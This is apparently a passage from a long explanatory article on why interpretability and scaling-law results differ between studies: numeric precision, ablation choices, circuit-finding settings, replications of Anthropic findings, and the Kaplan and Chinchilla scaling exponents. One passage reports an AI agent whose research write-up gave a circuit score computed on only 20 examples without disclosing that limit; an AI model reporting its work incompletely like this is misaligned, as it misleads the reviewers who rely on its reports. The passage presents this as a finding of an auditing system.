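The effect of precision in this table varies with what the researchers measured and how close the model was to a tie or an overflow. Within a single set of activations, Khatri found that changing the batch size in bf16 altered 2.1% of the model's next-token choices but only 0.14% of the probes' classifications. A probe has one boundary, and most examples are far from it, while the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often close in score.

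The effect of precision also depends on other settings. Du and colleagues tried to make bf16 and fp16 answers agree by recomputing the logits in fp32 whenever the top two were within 0.001 of each other. For TinyLlama, this raised the share of identical answers from 41% to 63%, but doing the final normalisation step in fp32 as well reduced it to 44%. For Qwen2.5-3B, recomputing the logits raised agreement by 3 points on an A10G GPU, 14 on an A100 and 20 on an L4.

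If the probes in studies A and B both read the statements at the end of the prompt, the closest match is Khatri's prompt results, where no change of format or batch size moved a probe's accuracy by more than 0.47 points. AUROC isn't accuracy, but this suggests that bf16 accounts for little of the 0.06 gap between the studies. The main reason for caution is that Khatri's tasks were easier. Khatri's probes were right about 85% to 99% of the time at the prompt, while study A's probe has an AUROC of only 0.80 and probably has more statements close to its decision boundary. Khatri's results at the generated tokens also hint that harder tasks are more sensitive to these changes, since accuracy moved by an average of 0.36 points on the film reviews and 0.20 points on the easier spam task.

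## How much can choices of method and parameter change by themselves?

Rounding rarely changed the result of a probe applied at the end of a prompt. Some choices of method have much larger effects, even when the model, data and computer stay the same.

### Two ways to remove an attention head

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways of ablating each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each test prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. A head's score was how much ablating it lowered the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word.

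Both methods set numbers to zero for the same nominal head on the same 100 prompts, but at different points in the calculation. Across the 144 heads, the two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.057. Their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Two random lists of five would also not overlap 84% of the time, so one method's top five did not help predict the other's.

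The difference comes from a matrix called the output projection. In GPT-2 small, each head computes 64 numbers for a token. The model joins the results of the layer's 12 heads into 768 numbers, then multiplies them by the output projection to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. As *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, this is the same as adding up a separate contribution from each head:

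attention output = *h*₁*W*₁ + *h*₂*W*₂ + … + *h*₁₂*W*₁₂

Here *h*₁ is the output of the first head and *W*₁ is the part of the output projection that applies to it. Zeroing a head's 64 numbers before the projection removes exactly that head's term. Zeroing 64 of the 768 numbers after the projection removes a small part of every head's contribution, so most of the intended head's contribution remains.

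Suppose a layer has two heads that each compute one number. The first head computes 2, which the projection turns into (2, 2). The second computes 3, which becomes (3, −3).

| Intervention | Attention output | What it removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (5, −1) | – |
| Zero the first head before the projection | (3, −3) | (2, 2) |
| Zero the first number after the projection | (0, −1) | (5, 0) |

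The second intervention is an easy mistake, and Huang found it in existing, unaudited code. Other teams intervene at the right point. For instance, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces a head's output immediately before the projection.

Noise can't explain the disagreement between the two methods. Huang repeated the whole analysis and got identical result files apart from the time stamp. When Huang applied the correct method to 100 new prompts, the rank correlation with the first 100 was 0.974, compared with 0.110 between the two methods. The methods also disagreed in DistilGPT2, a smaller model from the same family, where the correlation between them was 0.001.

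Huang also describes the average difference between the methods, 0.067 per head, as comparable to the average effect of the top five heads. This overstates the difference, since the top five averaged 0.412, about six times as much. But 0.067 is still large for a typical head, because it is an average over all 144 heads, and randomly chosen heads had an average effect of just 0.029.

### Which connections belong to the circuit?

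A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much circuits depend on the data and settings used to find them. They described each circuit by its edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

To score an edge, researchers replace the signal it carries and measure how the model's output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so Méloux and colleagues mostly used faster approximations based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each signal. They then combined each edge's scores across prompts and selected a circuit. This process involves at least three choices:

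- the estimator, meaning which gradient approximation to use
- the aggregation rule, such as the sum or the median of an edge's scores
- the type of patching, meaning whether the replacement signal comes from an altered prompt or is an average over prompts.

The aggregation rule can matter because some edges are important for only a few prompts. If one edge scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 on five prompts, and another scores 1 on each, the first ranks higher by sum but lower by median.

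Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. In one task, Greater-Than, the model had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. They highlight a fall in Jaccard overlap to 0.086 after changing both the aggregation rule and the type of patching, but they also report a run that changes only the patching. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

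| Aggregation | Replacement signal | Edges | Circuit error | Overlap with first circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | average | 28 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Sum | altered prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| Median | altered prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 |

We can use the circuits' sizes to work out an upper limit on the overlap between the second and third circuits. An overlap of 0.571 is 16/28, so the first circuit contains all 16 edges of the second. An overlap of 0.086 is 3/35, so the third circuit shares three edges with the first, and therefore at most three with the second. Changing only the aggregation rule left an overlap of at most 3/23, or 0.13. When the patching was changed first, the aggregation rule changed the circuit far more than the patching did. Méloux and colleagues don't report the fourth combination, the median with average signals, so we don't know whether this would also be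 true if the aggregation rule were changed first.

On a second task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, each of the other six circuits happened to differ from the reference circuit in only one choice.

| Single change | Overlap with reference circuit |
| --- | --- |
| Average signal instead of altered prompt | 0.96 |
| Median instead of sum | 0.84 |
| Average for each token position instead of altered prompt | 0.81 |
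| Another estimator (three alternatives) | 0.53 to 0.58 |

So the aggregation rule had a small effect here, though it had a large one on Greater-Than. On a third task, working out which of two people receives an object, switching from sum to median left an overlap of 0.18 in the same model. In GPT-2 small, the same switch changed no edges on that task.

The choice of prompts also matters. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with replacement, and found a circuit for each. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the average overlap between two of these circuits was 0.69 on verb agreement and 0.33 on Greater-Than. The comparisons in the tables above used the same prompts throughout, so these figures aren't their noise floor. But a second team that collected its own prompts could easily get an overlap of 0.33 on Greater-Than using the same method.

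Circuit error was much less sensitive to these choices than overlap was. On the third task, five of the Llama circuits had an error of 0.69, although their sizes ranged from 3 to 12 edges. Each of these circuits disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of the prompts, which makes them weak explanations of the behaviour, so it isn't surprising that they differ.

Even the averages across tasks are confounded, because Méloux and colleagues didn't run every test on every task. Circuit error averaged 0.30 with new datasets and 0.15 with paraphrased prompts, but they didn't paraphrase the prompts for verb agreement, the task with the highest errors for both Llama models. For the combinations of model and task that both tests covered, the averages were 0.16 with new datasets and 0.15 with paraphrased prompts.

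### A control with too few layers

A control experiment inside a single paper can also change several things at once. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) studied how a model's direction for a concept, such as sentiment or deception, rotates from layer to layer. The method divides the layers into regions and picks a "handoff layer" at the end of each, where the direction should have settled.

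To test whether these layers were special, Henry removed the concept's direction from the activations there and measured how well the final layer still separated texts that expressed the concept from texts that didn't. As a control, Henry removed the direction at another layer of supposedly matching depth.

In May 2026, Henry reported that this control confirmed the value of the handoff layers, which had an average advantage of 32.5 percentage points. In a rerun for the August version, the handoff layers did better in 361 of 382 comparisons (94.5%), with an average advantage of 41.9 points.

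But most concepts have more than one region. The handoff arm removed the direction at 2.57 layers on average, while the control removed it at only one. Henry had also matched the control layer to the shallowest handoff layer. On average, the control layer was 36% of the way through the model and the handoff layers were 64%. Removing a direction at a later layer has a built-in advantage, because the model has fewer layers left to rebuild it.

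Henry then gave the control one layer for every handoff layer, each at a similar depth. The handoff layers now won 263 of 493 comparisons (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance, and Henry withdrew the original claim. Without four models that had known measurement problems, the handoff layers won 61.2% of comparisons. The remaining advantage was statistically significant in one of eight analyses, which differed in which models were excluded and how the results were combined.

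The correction changed the depth of the control layers as well as their number, and it added 111 comparisons that the first control couldn't handle, so the fall of 41 points can't be attributed to the number of layers alone. In 453 of the 493 comparisons, at least one control layer now came from inside a region instead of after it.

We can bound how much the added comparisons affected the win rate. The handoff layers won at most 263 of the original 382 comparisons, or 68.8%, and they won that many only if they lost all 111 added ones. The win rate on the original comparisons therefore fell by at least 25.7 points because of the joint effect of the remaining changes. A run with several control layers, all near the depth of the original one, would have helped separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of their depth.

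### Zero or average?

Ablation also requires a choice of replacement value, usually zero or the component's average activation. The analysis in *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output of an attention head into two parts:

head output = average output + deviation for this input

Zero ablation removes both a head's average contribution and each prompt's deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a head contributes 6 on one prompt and 4 on another. Zero ablation removes the full 6 and 4, while mean ablation replaces both with 5, changing the first by −1 and the second by +1. If later layers depend only on a steady contribution of about 5, zero ablation could do great damage and mean ablation almost none.

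The two methods should therefore agree best when the average activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides some evidence for this. In five models with tiny average activations, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose average activations were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

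The choice of ablation method sometimes matters little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with zeros lowered performance on maths word problems by 40.6%, while replacing them with averages lowered it by 36.3%. The standard deviation between random subsets of the test was about 6 points, so this difference could easily be noise.

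Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied whether circuits are specific to their tasks and checked whether their conclusions depended on zero ablation. For six tasks and five models, they measured how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracted the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means the circuit isn't specific.

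They did this for circuits made of individual neurons within MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, and for circuits made of larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). They found the circuits with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP. They then reran the tests with mean ablation on the same circuits.

| Circuit made of | Found with | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
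| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large components | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Large components | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Neuron circuits were far more specific than component circuits in every version of the test, although the gaps changed by up to 6.7 points. A second team that used mean ablation and got 36.1 instead of 29.4 would still have confirmed this finding.

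The method for finding the circuits had a much larger effect on which components they contained. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So if a replication switched from EAP-IG to RelP and compared circuits by overlap, the second team would appear to have studied a different task. Yet the results from both methods support the conclusion about specificity.

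In other cases, the replacement value does change the conclusion. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied faithfulness, a score for how closely a model's output matches its normal output when researchers replace the signals outside a circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts got the better score.

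On Greater-Than, the score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. But zeros did better than average signals on the task of working out who receives an object, where Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits with one that earlier researchers had identified. The score favoured the worse circuit in 3.9% of those pairs with zeros and 33.9% with average signals.

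The circuits stayed fixed, so the replacement signals must have caused these changes. But Geng and colleagues decided which circuit was worse by testing both circuits with signals from other prompts. This test favours the version of the score that uses the same kind of signal, so it is risky to treat 53.4% as the error rate of zero ablation.

### Changing the quantity or changing the error

Rounding moves a result away from the value that exact arithmetic would give, so it makes sense to call the difference an error. Even the large increase in Pythia-70M's loss in bf16 was an error in this sense.

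Zero and mean ablation have no such shared target. Zero ablation measures the effect of removing a head's whole output, while mean ablation measures the effect of removing its variation between inputs. They would still give different answers with exact arithmetic and unlimited prompts, and neither result has to be wrong.

A useful test is to ask whether two methods would agree if the arithmetic were exact and the data unlimited.

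| Choice | Would the results agree? | What the choice changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fp32 or bf16, for a probe on the prompt | Yes | Error |
| One random sample of prompts or another | Yes | Error |
| Exact edge scores or a gradient approximation | Only if the approximation were perfect | Error |
| Sum or median across prompts | Not in general | Quantity |
| Zero or average as the replacement | Not in general | Quantity |
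| Zeroing before or after the output projection | Not in general | Quantity |

As the third row illustrates, more data doesn't remove every error. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact score of every edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's exact scores was often about half their mean, so an edge's importance itself varies between prompts. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts would reduce the random part of this extra variation, but not any consistent bias in the approximation.

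The last row is a special case because zeroing 64 numbers after the projection accurately measures what those numbers do. The mistake is reporting that measurement as the effect of a head.

This makes it hard to tell whether method choices or rounding have the larger effect. A correlation of 0.057 between two ablation methods and a change in 0.076% of Khatri's probe verdicts are on different scales, and only the second measures an error. Rounding can also change the quantity being measured if it alters the text that a probe reads. Still, if a second team gets a correlation near zero on the same model and prompts, it should check where its code intervenes before it attributes the result to the GPU.

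A replication that tests the original number should measure the same quantity, which means matching the point of intervention, the replacement value, the aggregation rule and the metric. It should vary the likely sources of error, such as the sample of prompts, the random seed and the number format. Huang wrote automatic tests for the point of intervention, which check that the code zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that the model's output returns to normal afterwards. A team can run such tests before comparing its results with those of other teams.

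Measuring a different quantity is worthwhile when the claim is broader than one measurement, as Li and Subramani's was. The second team should then report its result as a test of that broader claim, alongside a run with the original settings if possible. Otherwise, readers may mistake a difference between two quantities for an error in the first study.

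## What can published replications of findings about model internals show?

Three replications from 2026 retested findings about Anthropic's Claude models. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so each replicator had to use an open model, and each replication also differed from the original study in other ways.

| | Reading intermediate layers | Introspection | Planning a rhyme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
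| Original model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| New model | GPT-2 small and medium | Llama-3.1-405B | Four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families |
| Other changes | Code, amount of text, measure of success | Software, number format, number of concepts | Features and how they were found, prompts, steering strength |
| Varied alone on the new model | Amount of text, tokens left out | Layer, injection strength | Token position, steering strength, injected feature |

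### The J-lens on GPT-2

The logit lens, an older technique, takes the step that turns a model's final activation into logits and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, to see which tokens it points towards. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, added a correction for how representations change between layers. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, computes

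scores = *W* × norm(*J***h**)

where **h** is the activation, *W* is the "unembedding" matrix that produces the logits, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The matrix *J* records how a small change in **h** affects the final activations at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 text samples. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves **h** unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

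Gurnee and colleagues claimed that the J-lens finds meaningful words in layers where the logit lens gives noise. They used prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step and checked how highly each lens ranked the word for that step. The J-lens did best on all six kinds of prompt.

The GPT-2 replication instead measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would predict next. On 60 prompts, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. The two lenses practically tied at the remaining layer. The replicator concluded that the J-lens doesn't work on these models.

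But Gurnee and colleagues had already reported a similar result for Claude. In their appendix, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at matching the model's next-token predictions. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", because they designed the lens to show what the model is working with rather than what it is about to write. The replication therefore agrees with the original paper on the measure closest to one the paper used.

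The replicator also tested how well each lens predicted tokens up to five places ahead. This is a fairer test because *J* includes effects on later tokens. The J-lens was worse by about 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). The gap was smaller on GPT-2 medium, at 5.0 to 7.3 nats, although the replicator thought it widened with model size. Neither test shows whether the J-lens can recover unspoken steps in GPT-2.

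The replicator did rule out some coding errors. Setting *J* to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed gradients matched the effect of slightly changing the activations to within one part in a million. Another reimplementation, *JLence*, which covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, includes similar checks.

These checks can't show whether the replicator averaged the right gradients. On GPT-2 small, leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text sample improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, although it still lost at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference on Claude. The different results could come from an interaction between the model and the averaging method, but the two teams also measured success differently. The amount of text probably isn't the problem, because increasing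 it from 30 samples to 150 barely changed the GPT-2 results, and on Claude, 10 samples were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate steps.

A commenter on the original work had suggested that the J-lens partly reflects how common each token is. The replicator corrected for this, and the J-lens still performed worse at every layer. But token frequency explained one apparent success. When the replicator kept only the largest 1% of the entries in *J*, the J-lens performed better at 7 of 11 layers. Across the 60 prompts, only nine tokens ever ranked first, all of them filler such as commas. Common tokens are often a good guess, so the J-lens could score well without finding anything specific to the prompt.

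A more successful replication appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, which shows that they aren't limited to Claude.

Nanda's replication differed from the original paper in one detail. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". In Claude's middle layers, swapping the direction for the intermediate step changed answers more often than swapping the direction for the answer. Nanda found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some Qwen prompts. This weakens the evidence for a separate intermediate step on those prompts. Nanda also warns that some of the original paper's finer details may not generalise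 between models.

The two replications used different measures of success as well as different models. The J-lens worked on Qwen and apparently failed on GPT-2, but we can't conclude from this that it needs a large model.

### Introspection in Llama

Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, tested whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. Lindsey computed a direction for a concept, added it to the activations partway through the model, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model said yes, named the concept, did so before its own text could give the concept away, and remained coherent. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

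A replicator tried this on Llama-3.1-405B with two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps". None of the 400 trials succeeded, and there were no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The model wrote coherently under weak injections but didn't name the concept, while under strong ones it named the concept but wrote gibberish. The replicator also tried other layers and more strengths near the crossover, but neither worked.

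The 400 trials covered two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt, so each combination had only 20 trials. If the true success rate in one combination were 20%, the chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials would be about 1%, but with a true rate of 5% it would be 36%. The result is therefore good evidence against a success rate like Claude's in any combination tested, but weaker evidence against a low rate in just one of them.

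The replicator tentatively attributes the difference to Anthropic's post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey found no introspection in Claude models without post-training, which is some evidence for this. But Opus and Llama also differ in pretraining and probably in size, though Anthropic doesn't disclose Opus's size. The replicator also stored Llama's weights in 8 bits to save money, and injected the concepts with different software. The design can't separate the effect of post-training from the effects of these other differences.

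The replicator also argues that the result refutes the broader claim that large post-trained models can introspect in general. One counterexample would refute a universal claim, but Llama is a counterexample only if neither the 8-bit format nor the injection software caused the result. The replicator acknowledges that either might have. Strong injections changed the model's text, so we know they reached it, but we don't know that the set-up could have detected introspection if Llama were capable of it.

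The strict definition of success also affects the result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something was unusual without identifying the concept. A replication that counted detection alone as success might have reported partial agreement.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts the line. They used a transcoder, a separately trained network that breaks a model's internal computation into features, each ideally representing one concept. One poem began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude ended the next line with "rabbit".

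The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", injected one for "green", and measured the probability that the line would end differently. They did this at one token position at a time, and it had an effect only at the newline before the second line. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

*Planning or Improvisation*, by Jacopin, separates three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there in advance. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using models with up to 2.6 billion parameters.

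Only the first claim held. The effect had a single sharp peak in all seven combinations, as in the original. But in six of them the peak was at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and in the other it was one token earlier. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations, where the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

A reviewer objected that the peak might only show where an injection has the most direct influence on the next word. Jacopin tested this by injecting random features in three of the combinations. In 25 of 30 cases, the random feature also affected its own word most at the last token, although the effect was much smaller. The position of the peak is therefore poor evidence about planning.

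Most of Jacopin's prompts also stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing to plan. In a second experiment, the prompt stopped at the newline and the model had to write the whole line. With one of the Gemma transcoders, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line's rhyme didn't change to match it. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but this included lines that began with the injected word and then repeated it or rhymed with it at the end. Among lines where the word hadn't already appeared, the number fell from 20 to 4. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the data.

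The missing effect could still be due to how Jacopin found the features. The original team traced features back from a completed line. No tool was available to do this with the open transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. That search could miss features that represent a plan in some other way.

Jacopin's last experiment avoided this problem by using activation patching, which needs no transcoder or steering strength. The experiment gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme. Jacopin copied the activations at the newline from one poem to the other, at every layer, and the model wrote the fourth line. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. This difference could easily be chance, and the test could have detected a switching rate of about 1.4%. So the choice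 of features probably doesn't explain the missing newline effect in Gemma, though the model could still plan somewhere other than the newline.

Jacopin considers scale a plausible explanation but acknowledges that the experiments don't test it. Claude and Gemma differ in training as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) provide better evidence for scale, having found that planning grew stronger from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family. An earlier version of Jacopin's paper concluded that the small models improvise their rhymes. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed the conclusion to "not recovered".

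Jacopin tried eight values for the unreported steering strength, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 across the seven combinations, so a single guess would have understated the effect in most of them. The choice of injected feature mattered even more. In one Qwen model, changing it raised the injected word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times. The higher probability was still only 0.009, so a large ratio to a tiny baseline can be misleading. Changes in the software also moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 on identical weights.

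Jacopin also argues that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder and not on the model. Some evidence supports the claim about the transcoder. With the same Qwen model and rhyme, the best result was 33,860 times the baseline with one transcoder and 5.4 times with another. But the two strongest results came from Gemma and Llama with transcoders from one developer, while every Qwen result used transcoders from another. Model family and transcoder developer are completely confounded between these groups, so comparing the groups can't show that the model doesn't matter.

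### Reproducing the result before changing it

When the original model is public, a replicator can start from the original settings. Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete by giving the true answer or copying the false one. In GPT-2 small, they multiplied two heads' attention to the false answer by five. This raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, because these heads suppress copying.

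Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first repeated this on the same model, using a repaired version of the original code. The share of true answers rose from 5% to 46%. They then changed the prompts and the model.

| Version | True answers before | True answers after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording, "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
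| "Review" instead of "Redefine" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Validate" instead of "Redefine" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| Question instead of a repeated sentence | 49.8% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original wording | 15% | 22% |

The second and third rows show single-factor effects, because only one word of the prompt changed. Replacing "Redefine" with "Review" cut the share of true answers after the intervention by 15 points. The question format also used a different set of prompts, and its 94% excludes more than 1,300 cases in which the model gave neither answer. With those cases included, the share was 64%. The intervention had to target different heads in Llama, so that row combines a change of model with a change of intervention.

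Even the replication in the first row isn't an exact rerun. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that the model knew, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small got only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts right, so they filtered the prompts again. The small gap between 46% and 50% could therefore come from the data. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the intervention worked best on prompts about cars and computers, where product names often contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator".

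### Declining to name a cause

Aamir and Bin Adil compared their work with an earlier report by Genadi and colleagues (2026) that sycophancy can be read from individual attention heads. For every head in eight models, they computed a direction separating cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it kept it, and measured the direction's AUROC on held-out questions. The best of several hundred heads will score well by chance, so they shuffled the labels to measure how high the best head would score with no real signal.

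Aamir and Bin Adil say that their scan didn't reproduce the earlier finding. The two studies built their test conversations differently and took activations from different positions, so Aamir and Bin Adil rightly decline to say which difference was responsible.

The result also depends on their pass criterion. The best head in Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.840, above the first threshold of 0.821, which they would expect the best head to exceed by chance only 5% of the time. It failed because they also required each head to beat a second threshold based on its own shuffled scores, which was 0.924 for this head. They later concluded that the second threshold was unsuitable because the shuffled scores contained too many extreme values. With only the first threshold, four models pass instead of one. Some of the apparent disagreement with Genadi and colleagues may therefore come from the threshold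 rather than the models' activations. Passing wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, since some of the signal in the heads seems to come from the wording of the user's objection.

Aamir and Bin Adil were more willing to name a cause when one of their own results failed to replicate. They had found that Llama-3.2-1B was much more likely to give in to emotional objections than to simple ones, with an odds ratio of 4.0. When they used five wordings of each objection instead of one, the odds ratio was 0.86, and they concluded that the original effect came from the particular sentences. They had first checked that their new software reproduced their earlier overall rates on the original questions, which makes a software problem less likely. But they had also added questions, so the wording wasn't the only change. The five wordings included the original, so analyzing only the cases that used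 it could help separate the effect of the new wordings from that of the new questions.

### A discrepancy of 0.06

Access to the code can make a discrepancy much easier to explain. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that audits interpretability research by rerunning it. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

In one project, an AI agent looked for the circuit that a model uses to complete acronyms. Its report gave a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of the circuit's quality, but the audit got 0.72 in all three of its runs. The audit used the full dataset, while the original code had used only the first 20 examples, a limit not mentioned in the report. The human reviewer had noticed no problem.

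The number of examples is a convincing explanation, but Bai and colleagues don't report scoring the first 20 examples with the audit's code, which would confirm it. The audit also found its own circuit, which overlapped with the original one but may not have been identical. If the correlation was calculated across examples, using 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85. The audit's 0.72 is well inside that range, so the two results wouldn't conflict. The agreement between the three reruns doesn't change this, because none of them used a different 20 examples.

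## How was the disagreement between two scaling-law studies taken apart?

In 2024, two teams tried to explain why two earlier studies had given conflicting advice about how large a language model should be. One of the resulting papers, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues), started from the first study's settings and corrected them in steps until it got the second study's result. This case is about how to train models rather than what happens inside them, but the problem is the same as with studies A and B.

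### The best model size for a budget

The cost of training a model, measured in arithmetic operations, is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) and *D* is the number of training tokens. On a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to train on less text. A scaling law predicts the best size for each budget, usually as *N* ∝ *C*^*a*. The exponent *a* determines how to spend extra compute.

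| Exponent | Model size, with ten times the compute | Training tokens, with ten times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 7.6 times larger | 1.3 times more |
| 0.73 | 5.4 times larger | 1.9 times more |
| 0.50 | 3.2 times larger | 3.2 times more |

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found an exponent of 0.88 in their training runs. Most of these runs used the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each parameter update), which was inefficient. They estimated how much compute the runs would have needed with better batch sizes, and this adjustment lowered the exponent to 0.73.

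Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. To test their advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and trained on more than four times as much text. It did better on nearly every benchmark, although its optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), tokeniser and mix of data also differed from Gopher's. In a smaller but better controlled test, they trained the model sizes that the two laws recommended for the same budget, and the size from their own law reached a lower loss. These tests are good evidence for their law, but they don't explain why the earlier law was different.

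### Correcting one setting at a time

Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to about 900 million parameters. For each compute budget, they found the size with the lowest loss, and they fitted the exponent to these best sizes. They started with the batch size, learning-rate schedule and method of counting parameters that Kaplan and colleagues used. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

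| Version | Exponent (95% interval) | Compared with | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction of the first study | 0.835 (0.82 to 0.85) | – | – |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 (0.69 to 0.72) | Reproduction | −0.129 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 (0.59 to 0.62) | Last layer counted | −0.104 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to budget | 0.571 (0.56 to 0.59) | Shorter warm-up | −0.031 |
| Optimiser tuned, no decay | 0.497 (0.49 to 0.50) | Shorter warm-up | −0.105 |

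The last layer, or head, computes the logits for the next token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both the parameter count and the compute, along with the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), because models of different depths followed a single trend without the embeddings. But the head makes up 94% of the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained and only 8% of the largest. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are and seem to need much less compute. Counting the head reduces the size ratio between the largest and smallest models from about 2,500 to 174, so model size appears to grow more slowly with compute and the exponent falls.

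The next correction concerns the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the parameters. Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. In the first study, the warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters should train on only about 100 million tokens, less than 7% of the warm-up. Small budgets therefore favored smaller models trained on more text than would otherwise make sense, because those models could get past the warm-up. Larger budgets didn't have this problem, so the best model size grew too fast with budget. Porian and colleagues shortened the warm-up to one token per parameter.

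Tuning the optimiser lowered the exponent for a similar reason. The same small model would get only about 200 updates with the original batch size of about 524,000 tokens, but about 2,500 with its tuned batch size of about 41,000. Smaller batches let larger models get enough updates on small compute budgets, which raises the best model size at those budgets and flattens the trend. Porian and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and β₂, which controls how the optimiser averages over past updates.

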